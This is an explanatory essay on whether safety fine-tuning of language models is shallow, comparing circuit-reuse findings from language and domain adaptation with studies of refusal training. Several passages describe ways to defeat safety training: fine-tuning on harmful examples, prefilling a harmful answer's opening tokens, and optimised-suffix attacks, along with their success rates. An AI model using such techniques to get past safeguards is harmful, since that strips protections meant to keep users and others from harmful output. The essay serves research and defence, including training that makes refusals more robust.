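# What language and domain adaptation can tell us about how deep safety fine-tuning goes

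## The question, and what "only reroutes existing circuits" would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no training in following instructions or declining requests.

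Continued pretraining trains a model further on the same next-token task, using a large new body of text, often billions of tokens. It is called language adaptation when the text is in a language the model handled badly, and domain adaptation when the text comes from a field such as code or mathematics.

Other methods train on prompts and responses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example prompts with the responses they want, and training makes those responses more probable. Preference optimisation raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from human judgements.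 Safety fine-tuning uses such methods to make a model decline harmful requests and follow safety rules. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach as a mix of SFT and preference-based methods such as RLHF and DPO.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. The components are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. In the well-studied induction circuit, a "previous token head" marks each token with the token that came before it. An "induction head" in a later layer uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the circuit makes "Lovelace" a likely continuation of the next "Ada".

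### The inference

Some studies of language and domain adaptation have found that the adapted models go on using circuits they already had. From there a reader can get to a conclusion about safety in a few steps:

1. Adapting a model to a new language or field on billions of tokens reuses its existing circuits.
2. Safety fine-tuning uses far less data than that.
3. Training on less data changes a model less.
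4. So safety fine-tuning only reroutes existing circuits.

Reuse means that the trained model performs the new behaviour with components that did related work before training. Rerouting is a stronger claim, that training changes only the conditions under which existing circuits are active, not what they compute. The argument concludes that safety fine-tuning only reroutes, but premises 1 to 3, even if true, support only the weaker claim that it reuses at least as much as language adaptation does. A model can reuse most of its existing components while also building something new.

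The other weak point is premise 3. The argument is that if even the large intervention left the machinery in place, the small one surely did. This follows only if both interventions can be compared on a single scale. Here that scale would be the amount of change, determined almost entirely by the quantity of data. The dispute is mostly about whether such a scale exists.

A weaker version of this conclusion, with "primarily" in place of "only", has serious support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings, says recent experiments suggest that current fine-tuning methods "primarily make shallow edits to existing model representations and circuitry". It adds that harmlessness training may therefore be easy to undo, citing further fine-tuning that removes refusals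 and interventions on a model's activations while it runs. It also cites Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning improved capabilities mainly by enhancing existing circuits, and experiments in which fine-tuning left a removable wrapper over an intact capability. This evidence comes from studies of fine-tuning itself, so the argument does not depend on extrapolating from training on billions of tokens to training on thousands of examples.

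Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more reserved in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety. They accept that refusal can depend on localised directions or layers in particular model families. But they treat accounts in which safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations as hypotheses about specific models and interventions, and they do not think this work justifies a general distinction between "deep" and "shallow" alignment. They also point out that bypassing a refusal does not by itself reveal the training mechanism that produced it. The survey adds no new circuit experiments. It is cautious because it limits each result to the model family studied until someone replicates it in another. The two works seem to disagree more about how far the findings generalise than about the findings themselves.

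Some of the disagreement is also about the word "shallow". Researchers use it for at least five different properties, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Small or low-rank weight changes

In the most literal sense, a stage of training is shallow if its update, the change it makes to the model's weights, touches few weights or has low rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix of changes. An unrestricted update to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million free numbers. A rank-8 update is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, so 65,536 numbers describe it. LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, restricts updates to this form and typically trains less than 1% as many parameters as the model has.

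Safety fine-tuning would not be shallow in this sense if its update spread across much of the network and compressing the update to low rank removed the safety behaviour. The success of LoRA doesn't settle this, because it shows that a low-rank update can be enough, not what unrestricted training does. Even a small update could change what a component computes if it altered the right weights, and that would be more than rerouting.

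### The same components, active at different times

Suppose a base model already has components that continue "I cannot" into a polite refusal. Safety fine-tuning would be rerouting in the strict sense, and shallow in that sense, if it merely made those components active whenever a request is harmful. This claim would be false if the new behaviour depended on a component that computes something no component of the base model computed, or if an old component now responded differently to the same inputs.

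Testing this requires a view on when two circuits count as the same, and the answer is less obvious than it looks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

- they perform the same function;
- they sit in similar positions;
- they appear at a similar point in training;
- they stand in the same relations to other components;
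- they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine random initialisations of each. The heads emerged at about the same time across models and initialisations, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more.

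Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base is easier, because the two share a layout and every head has an obvious counterpart. But the shared layout shows only that two heads have the same position, and a claim of rerouting requires that they also have the same function. Similar attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient to show that, as Trott says of his own measurements.

### An old capability that survives and can return

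The question here is what happened to the behaviour that training suppressed. Safety fine-tuning is shallow in this sense if the model retains the ability to give harmful answers and can be made to use it again with little effort. For example, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. The share of harmful test instructions the model complied with rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

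Fast relearning alone does not prove that the behaviour survived, though, because the same 100 examples might quickly teach compliance to a model that had never had it. A relearning test therefore needs a control, which is a comparable model that never had the behaviour and is retrained in the same way. The claim of survival holds only if the safety-tuned model recovers the behaviour much faster than the control. Qi and colleagues did not run that control, but they did find that the base model complied with 68.6% of the harmful instructions before any safety training, so the capability was already there.

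### An effect on the first few response tokens only

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" in yet another sense. They call safety alignment shallow if training mainly changed the model's output probabilities over the first few tokens of a response, enough to start a refusal. Depth here refers to how far into the response the changes extend, not to the layers of the network.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and generated a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then ran each fixed answer through a safety-tuned model and through its base model, and at every position k computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

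D(k) = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here x is the instruction, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, v ranges over the vocabulary, and π is the probability a model assigns. The divergence is zero where the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. So once a harmful answer has begun, the safety-tuned model predicts its continuation much as the base model does.

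When Qi and colleagues forced the untuned Llama 2 base model to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few opening words gave a model with no safety training most of the apparent safety of a tuned one. Opening words can also make a tuned model less safe. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given forty tokens, 57.0%.

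They attribute this to the training data. People who write SFT examples have no reason to write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. RLHF rewards the model's own responses, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training rarely includes a harmful opening to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a more formal account with two conditions: the model is well aligned over the first few response tokens, and past some later position its probabilities stay close to the base model's. It traces the pattern to a language model's tendency to continue as it began. Once a refusal has started, the rest of it is already likely, so gradients at late positions are small and the learning signal is concentrated at the start. The late-position part of the derivation holds for any form of alignment objective.

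High divergence at late positions on harmful text would count against shallowness, as would a return to refusal after a harmful opening. Recent training methods achieve at least the first. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety with verifiable rewards, reports divergence from the base model that stays high across token positions on safety data and very low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the early-token pattern as established for current models, but in its own trained model the divergence spreads over a passage of assessment, peaks around a decision token and then fades. Confinement to the first tokens therefore seems to result from common training recipes, and other recipes avoid it. KL divergence compares outputs, so its value does not identify the components that produced it.

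### A short program that is enough to adapt the model

The last sense comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here mostly means learning to be a useful assistant. The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

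Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with program length. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional version, C(T_δ | θ), lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them toward the program's size. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ). For example, a program for school mathematics would be enormous if written from scratch, but one that can call on a pretrained model may only need to steer it.

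To estimate these lengths, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python programs that adapt a model. They counted the bits in each script and in any compressed prompts, training examples or adapter weights it carried, but excluded standard software libraries. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

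Reaching the best scores could take far more information. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K up to about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible to reach, and that post-training lets it be reached with little added information.

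A short program can produce a large weight change. It can consist of a few compressed examples and an instruction to train on them, and that training may move every weight in the model. At one bit per parameter, a record of the changes to SmolLM3 would take 3 × 10⁹ bits, while the whole GSM8K training set in the study takes about 3 × 10⁷ bits.

A claim that adaptation is shallow in this sense is hard to refute. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so experiments can only set upper limits on it, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. The best available evidence against shallowness would be repeated failure to reach a given performance with fewer than a stated number of bits, after trying prompts, small training sets and adapters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold below which adaptation counts as superficial, because they see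 no principled way to choose one. Their main tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so their kilobyte figures are not measurements of safety training.

### Deep in one sense, shallow in another

A second experiment by Qi and colleagues separates these properties. They wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", each made of a harmful instruction, the opening of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. In half the draws the harmful opening was empty, and in the rest it was 1 to 100 tokens long. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, together with ordinary instructions included to preserve its other behaviour.

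The model diverged much more from the base model on late tokens of harmful answers. With forty harmful tokens already in place, the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Other attacks also became less effective. On one benchmark, the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

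By the token measure, the new model's safety training was deep, because it reached far into the response. Yet fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo that training and bring back the harmful capability, which had remained in the model. In several cases this attack succeeded less often than it did on the original model.

The experiment also bears on premise 3. Training on just 256 safety examples changed the model's behaviour at positions that Meta's original alignment training had barely affected. Because the model had already been through that earlier training, the experiment doesn't cleanly compare small datasets with large ones. Still, the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

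### When a finding carries over

Once these senses are distinguished, the inference is an example of the general problem of applying a causal finding from a studied setting to another one. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses it at length in *Across the Boundaries*, with examples from toxicology and social policy. The crudest method is what Steel calls simple induction, which assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out an odd consequence in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on the book: the less anyone knows about the two settings, the fewer differences they know of, and the easier it becomes to extrapolate.

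The obvious fix, requiring the settings to match in the respects that matter causally, leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers extrapolate because they cannot fully study the target. If they must first know how the target works to establish the match, they no longer need to extrapolate.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare the two settings only at the stages where a difference is likely to change the result. His main example is the choice between rats and mice as a model for how aflatoxins affect humans. These mould poisons cause cancer in rats but, in the experiments, not in mice. In the first phase of metabolism, all three species process the poison in much the same way, though mice do it faster. In the second phase, mice detoxify it extremely well, while rats and humans do not. The rat is therefore the better model, which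 a comparison of only the first phase would have missed.

Khosrowi (2021) argues in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that more ambitious conclusions need stronger assumptions about how the settings relate. For example, it takes less to support "the intervention has some effect there too" than "it has the same effect". "Safety fine-tuning only reroutes" is an ambitious conclusion because it excludes every other kind of change. Khosrowi also treats the circle as a matter of degree, since the more we can establish from evidence about the target alone, the less the borrowed finding contributes. Toxicologists can't ethically feed aflatoxins to people, but anyone with enough computing power can examine the internals of a safety-tuned model whose weights are public. Evidence from language adaptation is therefore useful only to the extent that direct tests on such models are scarce or hard to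 interpret.

Adaptation and safety training should be compared on data volume, objective and novelty. Of these, only data volume is part of the inference from one to the other, where it is used as support. The objectives differ because continued pretraining rewards predicting running text, while preference optimisation also penalises particular responses, which next-token training on new text does not directly do. Novelty depends on whether the base model could already do what the training is meant to teach. If it could, we should expect reuse however much data is used. The Llama 2 base model completed a refusal once it was given the opening words, which suggests that refusing is not entirely new.

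The comparison is between Llama 2 7B, which researchers adapted to Basque, and base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, which researchers safety-tuned on 20,000 examples. The two cases differ in both data volume and the kind of behaviour taught, so we could not tell which of these caused any difference between their circuits.

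## Sorting the language and domain results by the training that produced them

Premise 1 is that adapting a model to a new language or field on billions of tokens reuses its existing circuits. To support this directly, a study would need a model that existed before the adaptation, a training run on billions of tokens, and a comparison of the circuits before and after. The studies behind the claim used different kinds of training, so they meet different combinations of these requirements. Some researchers examined models that had learned all their languages in a single pretraining run. Others adapted a finished model on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and only a few used continued pretraining.

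### Models that learned their languages together

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, tested whether a model uses the same components for the same grammatical task in English and Chinese. In their main task, a text names two people, repeats one of the names as the giver of something, and stops where the receiver's name belongs. If Susan and Mary are in a bar and Susan gives someone a drink, the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2, an English model, had found a circuit for this task in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

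Zhang and colleagues ran 50 English and 50 Chinese examples of the name task through BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, and recorded how often each attention head contributed strongly. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated English task, so part of the overlap may come from heads that are active in almost any task. The researchers then used path patching, which replaces a component's activation with the value it has on an altered input and measures the effect on the answer. Most of the heads that mattered in English also mattered in Chinese, and they had the same roles.

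The sharing was less complete where the grammars differ, as with the past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, another small multilingual model, relied on heads that copy the verb in both languages, but heads that favour past-tense forms were active mainly in English. For English, the model also relied on the last few feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. When Zhang and colleagues disabled those layers, the correct verb was the model's top prediction in 18% of English examples, down from 58%, and in 24% of Chinese examples, down from 25%.

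Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and six models, one of them Llama 2 7B. The models had to complete verb conjugations. Each test used two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, and therefore in the correct verb ending. While the model processed one of them (the "corrupted" prompt), the researchers replaced the output of a single attention head h with its output on the other (the "clean" prompt). They then computed how far this restored the clean prompt's answer:

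R(h) = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ is the model's score for the clean prompt's ending minus its score for the competing ending. (The full formula has a small constant in the denominator for numerical stability.) R(h) is 0 if the head makes no difference and 1 if it restores the whole preference by itself.

Repeating this for every head produces a map of the heads that matter in each language. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between two languages' maps in the same model was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns the test contrasted. On a related measure, these languages had much less in common with Chinese, Swedish and others whose verbs stay the same. English fell in between, and resembled the conjugating languages most in the third person singular, where its verbs take a distinct ending.

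Both studies support the view that a multilingual model shares components between languages to the extent that the languages need the same computation. But neither study trained an English model on a new language. Gidi and colleagues also examined eight checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, and the similarity between languages generally rose during training. The shared circuitry formed while the model was learning all its languages, not through a new language reusing an existing circuit.

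One of the paper's side experiments does concern post-training. It compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, including Llama 2 7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found only small changes in the similarity between languages, in no consistent direction. This is weak evidence about safety fine-tuning, because the experiment measured similarity between languages within each model, not between each head before and after tuning. There is also little reason for instruction tuning to change how a model conjugates verbs.

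### Convergence and inheritance

A circuit shared by two models counts as reuse only if one model inherited it from the other, as when continued pretraining starts from existing weights. Two models can also learn the same circuit independently because it is a good solution to the task.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of convergence. They repeated the name task with GPT-2 small, trained on English, and a distilled version of CPM, trained on Chinese. The two models have the same architecture and size but were trained separately, so neither could have inherited anything from the other. Path patching found largely the same circuit in both, although GPT-2 had heads that lower the correct name's score, while CPM had heads that suppress the repeated name. A similar circuit in two languages, or in two models, is therefore not enough to establish reuse.

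A circuit's position in the network is better evidence of whether later training kept it or learned it again. The same kind of head can appear in very different places when training starts from different random weights, as Trott found with previous-token heads. If a circuit stays in exactly the same heads after a later stage of training, convergence is an unlikely explanation.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, ran this test on induction heads. They trained a 127-million-parameter "donor" model on 100 million words. They then replaced its tokenizer, token embeddings and output layer, which removed everything tied to the first vocabulary, and trained it on fresh English text. They ran this second stage three times with different random seeds.

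Without a donor, three runs from the same random network body formed induction heads in completely different places, with an overlap of 0.00 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of heads. The overlap was 0.83 with a donor trained on English and 0.87 with a donor trained only on sequences of part-of-speech tags. The induction heads that all three runs shared were exactly the donor's.

Fittschen and colleagues also showed that this circuit accounted for most of the benefit of having a donor. They copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from the English donor into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words of training, that model had 79% of the full donor's advantage. Copying the first layer with six random heads gave only 37%. When they re-randomised the circuit but kept the rest of the donor, 6% remained. They also wrote a version of the circuit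 into random weights by hand, using a few measurements of the donor, and it worked as well as the full donor. The benefit therefore came from what the circuit does and didn't require any stored knowledge of English.

The benefit faded with more second-stage training. After 10 million words, the best English donor had lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 45%, but after 300 million words the difference was about 1%. Models without a donor had formed their own induction heads after roughly 15 to 30 million words. With enough data, a model that inherited a circuit can therefore perform almost identically to one that built its own, and telling them apart requires examining their internals.

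Another donor was trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets, and had no induction heads after training. Models that started from it had to build their own, and across three runs these formed in 19 different heads. With the same second-stage training, models reused a suitable circuit if one was available and built a new one otherwise. These models are very small and the study dissected only one mechanism, so the exact figures may not hold for a 7-billion-parameter model.

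### Adaptation on thousands of examples

In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) adapted Llama 2 7B to Javanese and Sundanese. They found that training only the outermost 25% of its layers came within 2–3% of the performance from training every layer. The middle layers kept their old weights and still worked for the new languages. However, the training data makes this weaker evidence for premise 1 than it first appears.

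The model was trained for one pass on 52,000 instruction-response pairs, machine-translated from an English dataset. Even at 500 tokens per pair, that would be 26 million tokens, or about half a percent of the Basque corpus. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining. It is therefore closer to safety-tuning a model on 20,000 examples than to adapting one to Basque, and it can't show that circuits survive training on billions of tokens.

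Salim and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence about which layers a small fine-tuning run needs to change. They trained the model many times, each time unfreezing a different block of layers. For translating single words into the new languages, training the last ten layers gave high accuracy, while training the first ten brought no gain. For translating out of the new languages, the early layers mattered most. They then trained only eight layers at a time, starting with four near each end and moving both groups inward step by step. Performance dropped as the groups moved inward, and training only the central eight left the model translating words about as badly as it had before training.

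These experiments show which layers are sufficient to train, but not how much the middle layers change when training is free to change them. They also don't show whether training adjusted existing components in the outer layers or created new ones. Researchers can separate those possibilities by restricting training to a known circuit and comparing the result with sparse updates elsewhere, as *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) does for low-resource languages.

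Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, used still less data, with 5,000 examples per language. They worked with three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and fine-tuned them with LoRA. For each task they trained one set of LoRA weights on English examples and another on translated examples, then blended the two:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_English + α · θ_target

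The model has the English weights at α = 0 and the target-language weights at α = 1. If its performance in the target language stays level from one to the other, training on English had already found a solution that works in that language.

This was true of most models and languages on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a passage. It mostly failed on mathematics, but that result rests on only four combinations of model and language, because target-language training had made the model worse in the other 23. In most of the four, Lee and colleagues repaired the mismatch by training only the first third of the layers on 500 more target-language problems. Training the middle third also worked, but training the last third helped little.

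Which layers have to change depends on the task. Salim and colleagues could leave the middle layers unchanged for word translation, but changing them helped with mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that performance stayed level as they blended weights, as one would expect if English and the target language use the same machinery. They compared weights and performance but did not trace circuits, so their results don't identify that machinery.

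### Continued pretraining on Basque

Less than 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining data was Basque. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps on a corpus of 4.7 billion Basque tokens. Each step covered up to about a million tokens, so the run covered roughly 10 billion, or about two passes through the corpus.

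The researchers compared a run on Basque alone with a run in which English text made up 20% of the tokens. Mixing in some of the original kind of training data is called replay. Besides perplexity, they measured accuracy on four sets of Basque multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score about 26%.

They also built a test of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The test requires no knowledge of Basque. One prompt might show several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and end with a list that has no answer. The model has to infer the rule without instructions.

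| Version of Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy on Basque questions | In-context learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 23.64 | 27.43% | 44.67% |
| Basque with 20% English | 3.35 | 34.14% | 43.43% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89% | 20.12% |
| Basque, with English in the first 10% of steps | 3.08 | 35.12% | 42.94% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 2.98 | 34.89% | 42.66% |
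| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03% | 39.61% |

The runs with and without English learned to predict Basque text about equally well, but only the run with English kept nearly all of the model's original in-context learning ability. In the run without English, in-context learning accuracy fell almost to zero in the first few steps and then climbed slowly to 20.12%, less than half the starting level.

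The loss also limited what the model could do in Basque. To answer the multiple-choice questions, it had to know the language and follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt. The Basque-only model had learned much of the language but scored barely above its starting point on the questions.

Elhady and colleagues also measured how far each run's weights moved from their starting values. The weights of the Basque-only run had moved 7 times as far as those of the run with English after 100 steps, and 15 times as far after 1,000. They moved further in the first ten steps than the weights of the run with English did in all 10,000.

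This is a problem for premise 3, the claim that less data means less change. The two runs used the same model, number of steps and batch size. Only one fifth of the text differed, and that was enough to produce a 15-fold difference in weight change.

### Why reuse depended on replay

Elhady and colleagues attribute the loss to the sudden switch of language. Llama 2 predicts Basque badly at first, so training makes large changes to its weights. If every example is in Basque, training favors updates that improve Basque predictions even if they damage a skill the model learned from English. Including some English examples counteracts those updates, because they make the model worse on the English text. The model then still has the skill when it knows enough Basque to apply it.

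Their other experiments fit this explanation. English was necessary only in the first 1,000 steps, after which the model could train on Basque alone with no further harm. They also got nearly the same result without any English by averaging the weights. After each step, they set the weights to 92% of their previous value plus 8% of the new one, which slowed the early movement. Replay was therefore one way of protecting the old skill, and the successful methods all limited how far the weights moved early on.

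Staying close to the starting weights was not enough for good adaptation, though. With LoRA, the weights moved even less than they did with English in the training mix. The model kept most of its in-context learning but made little use of it in the new language, scoring only 28.03% on the Basque questions.

Models also differed in how much protection they needed. Llama 3.1 8B already scored 42% on the Basque questions before adaptation, and its in-context learning ended at 42.04% with English in the training mix and 41.19% without it. The new data presumably disrupted this model less because it already handled some Basque. Replay did not always work, though. When Elhady and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B to Arabic, in-context learning fell from 44.67% to 32.60% even with English in the mix, and for Indonesian it fell to 30.79%.

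So training on billions of tokens does not preserve existing abilities by default. The Basque model may be cited as an example of reuse, but its training recipe protected the old ability. Even there, reuse is inferred from behaviour, because Elhady and colleagues examined no circuits. The model plausibly kept the same circuits, since its weights moved so little and its scores hardly changed, but the scores do not show which attention heads produced them.

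### Circuits that change as a model learns facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, did trace circuits through continued pretraining, but on much less text. They generated 10 million tokens of short biographies with made-up details such as a person's city, field of study and employer, then trained four models with 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters on this text for 7 to 25 passes. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to recalling a fact, and kept the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

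The circuits developed in two phases. At first, their layout, meaning the set of important connections, changed quickly. In the two GPT-2 models, "mover heads", which carry information about the person to the position where the model must answer, made up almost none of the circuit at the start and then a growing share of it. In the second phase, the layout settled while recall kept improving. To test whether the layout mattered, Ou and colleagues took GPT-2 Small's weights at each checkpoint and restricted the model to the connections of an earlier or later circuit. Layouts from after the turning point between the phases ended up performing 54% better on average than layouts from before it.

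Some of this is reuse. The models learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people, so their existing knowledge helped. Ou and colleagues counted only the mover heads inside the circuit, so those heads may have existed before training and joined the circuit during it. But rerouting does not fit the second phase, because Ou and colleagues interpret the later gains as improvements in what the existing components compute.

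They then trained the adapted GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies. More than 60% of the circuit's connections changed. When they replayed some of the first set during this training, the model forgot less and parts of the earlier circuit became active again. Replay helped preserve old circuits here too, and the evidence comes directly from inside the model.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found that a model's circuit changed quickly during training on real text. They trained instruction-tuned models on 9,171 Wikipedia articles, in versions newer than those in the pretraining data. In Llama 3.2 1B, they analyzed the circuit for answering questions about countries' heads of state. Most of the connections in the original circuit dropped out during the first pass through the articles, and the overlap with that circuit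 kept shrinking afterwards.

The fine-tuning runs used LoRA and changed only two kinds of matrices in the attention layers. The intervention was shallow in terms of weight changes, but the measured circuit changed a great deal. If the amount of training data determined the amount of change, runs this small should have left the circuits mostly intact.

There are reasons to be cautious about that result. The models' recall was unstable, with facts appearing in one pass and disappearing in the next, so the turnover may have occurred because the models never formed a stable mechanism. Overlap scores are also hard to interpret, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports large swings in the consistency of circuits between checkpoints of a single pretraining run. Both studies are about learning facts, but adapting a model to a field involves more than that. Training on code or mathematics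 can use 20 billion tokens or more and has to teach skills as well.

None of the studies discussed here compares circuits before and after adaptation on billions of tokens. The Basque experiments used that much data but did not examine circuits. The circuit comparisons come from the experiments on new facts, which used far less data. Premise 1 is itself an extrapolation from one kind of training to another.

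| Study | Type of training | Amount of data | What it shows about reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, on several languages or on one | Full pretraining | English and Chinese share a circuit, but separately trained models converge on much the same one |
| Gidi and colleagues | Pretraining on several languages | Full pretraining | Languages share heads for the same grammatical operation; no earlier model to inherit from |
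| Fittschen and colleagues | Two pretraining stages, with the vocabulary reset between them | 100 million words, then up to 300 million | Direct evidence of inheritance where the donor had the circuit; new construction where it did not |
| Salim and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning in a new language | 52,000 examples | Unchanged middle layers can serve a new language; no circuits traced |
| Lee and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on tasks in different languages | 5,000 examples per language | English training often carries over, but mostly not in mathematics; no circuits traced |
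| Elhady and colleagues | Continued pretraining in a new language | 4.7-billion-token corpus, 10,000 steps | In-context learning survived in Llama 2 7B when replay or weight averaging limited early changes; no circuits traced |
| Ou and colleagues | Continued pretraining on new facts | 10 million tokens, repeated 7 to 25 times | Existing knowledge helps, while circuits change in layout and then in computation |
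| Mousavi and colleagues | Continued pretraining on updated facts, with LoRA | 9,171 articles, repeated 10 times | Most of the original circuit's connections drop out in the first pass |

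## Checking whether the measurements can show reuse

Arguments about how deeply training changes a model rest on measurements of how much the weights changed, how far two circuits overlap, and how quickly a lost skill returns. None of these directly tests whether a trained model reuses old components to produce a new behaviour.

### Counting the weights that changed

The simplest measure compares a model's weights before and after a stage of training and reports the share that stayed the same:

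sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (total number of weights)

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to publicly released models. Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation had left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Since developers often use preference optimisation for safety, this looks like evidence that safety training is shallow.

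The changes were spread across the layers. Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except in the layer normalisation, which hardly changed. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues reported rank, the updates had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. So the updates were small by one standard for "shallow", the share of weights changed, and close to the maximum by another, rank. Training that alters only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix changes 0.02% of the entries, but the update has the full rank of 4,096. Conversely, a rank-8 LoRA update can change every entry.

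The researchers also repeated a DPO run from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The second model did at least as well on the tests, and all its weights were within 0.0001 of the first model's. Changing those weights was therefore enough to reproduce the first run's results, but the experiment does not show whether the components they belong to compute anything new.

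Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the sparsity to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. Safety-tuning a base model on refusals it would rarely write could therefore change almost all of its weights. But it might not, since one model in their survey kept 76.9% of its weights unchanged after ORPO, a preference method, was applied directly to the base model.

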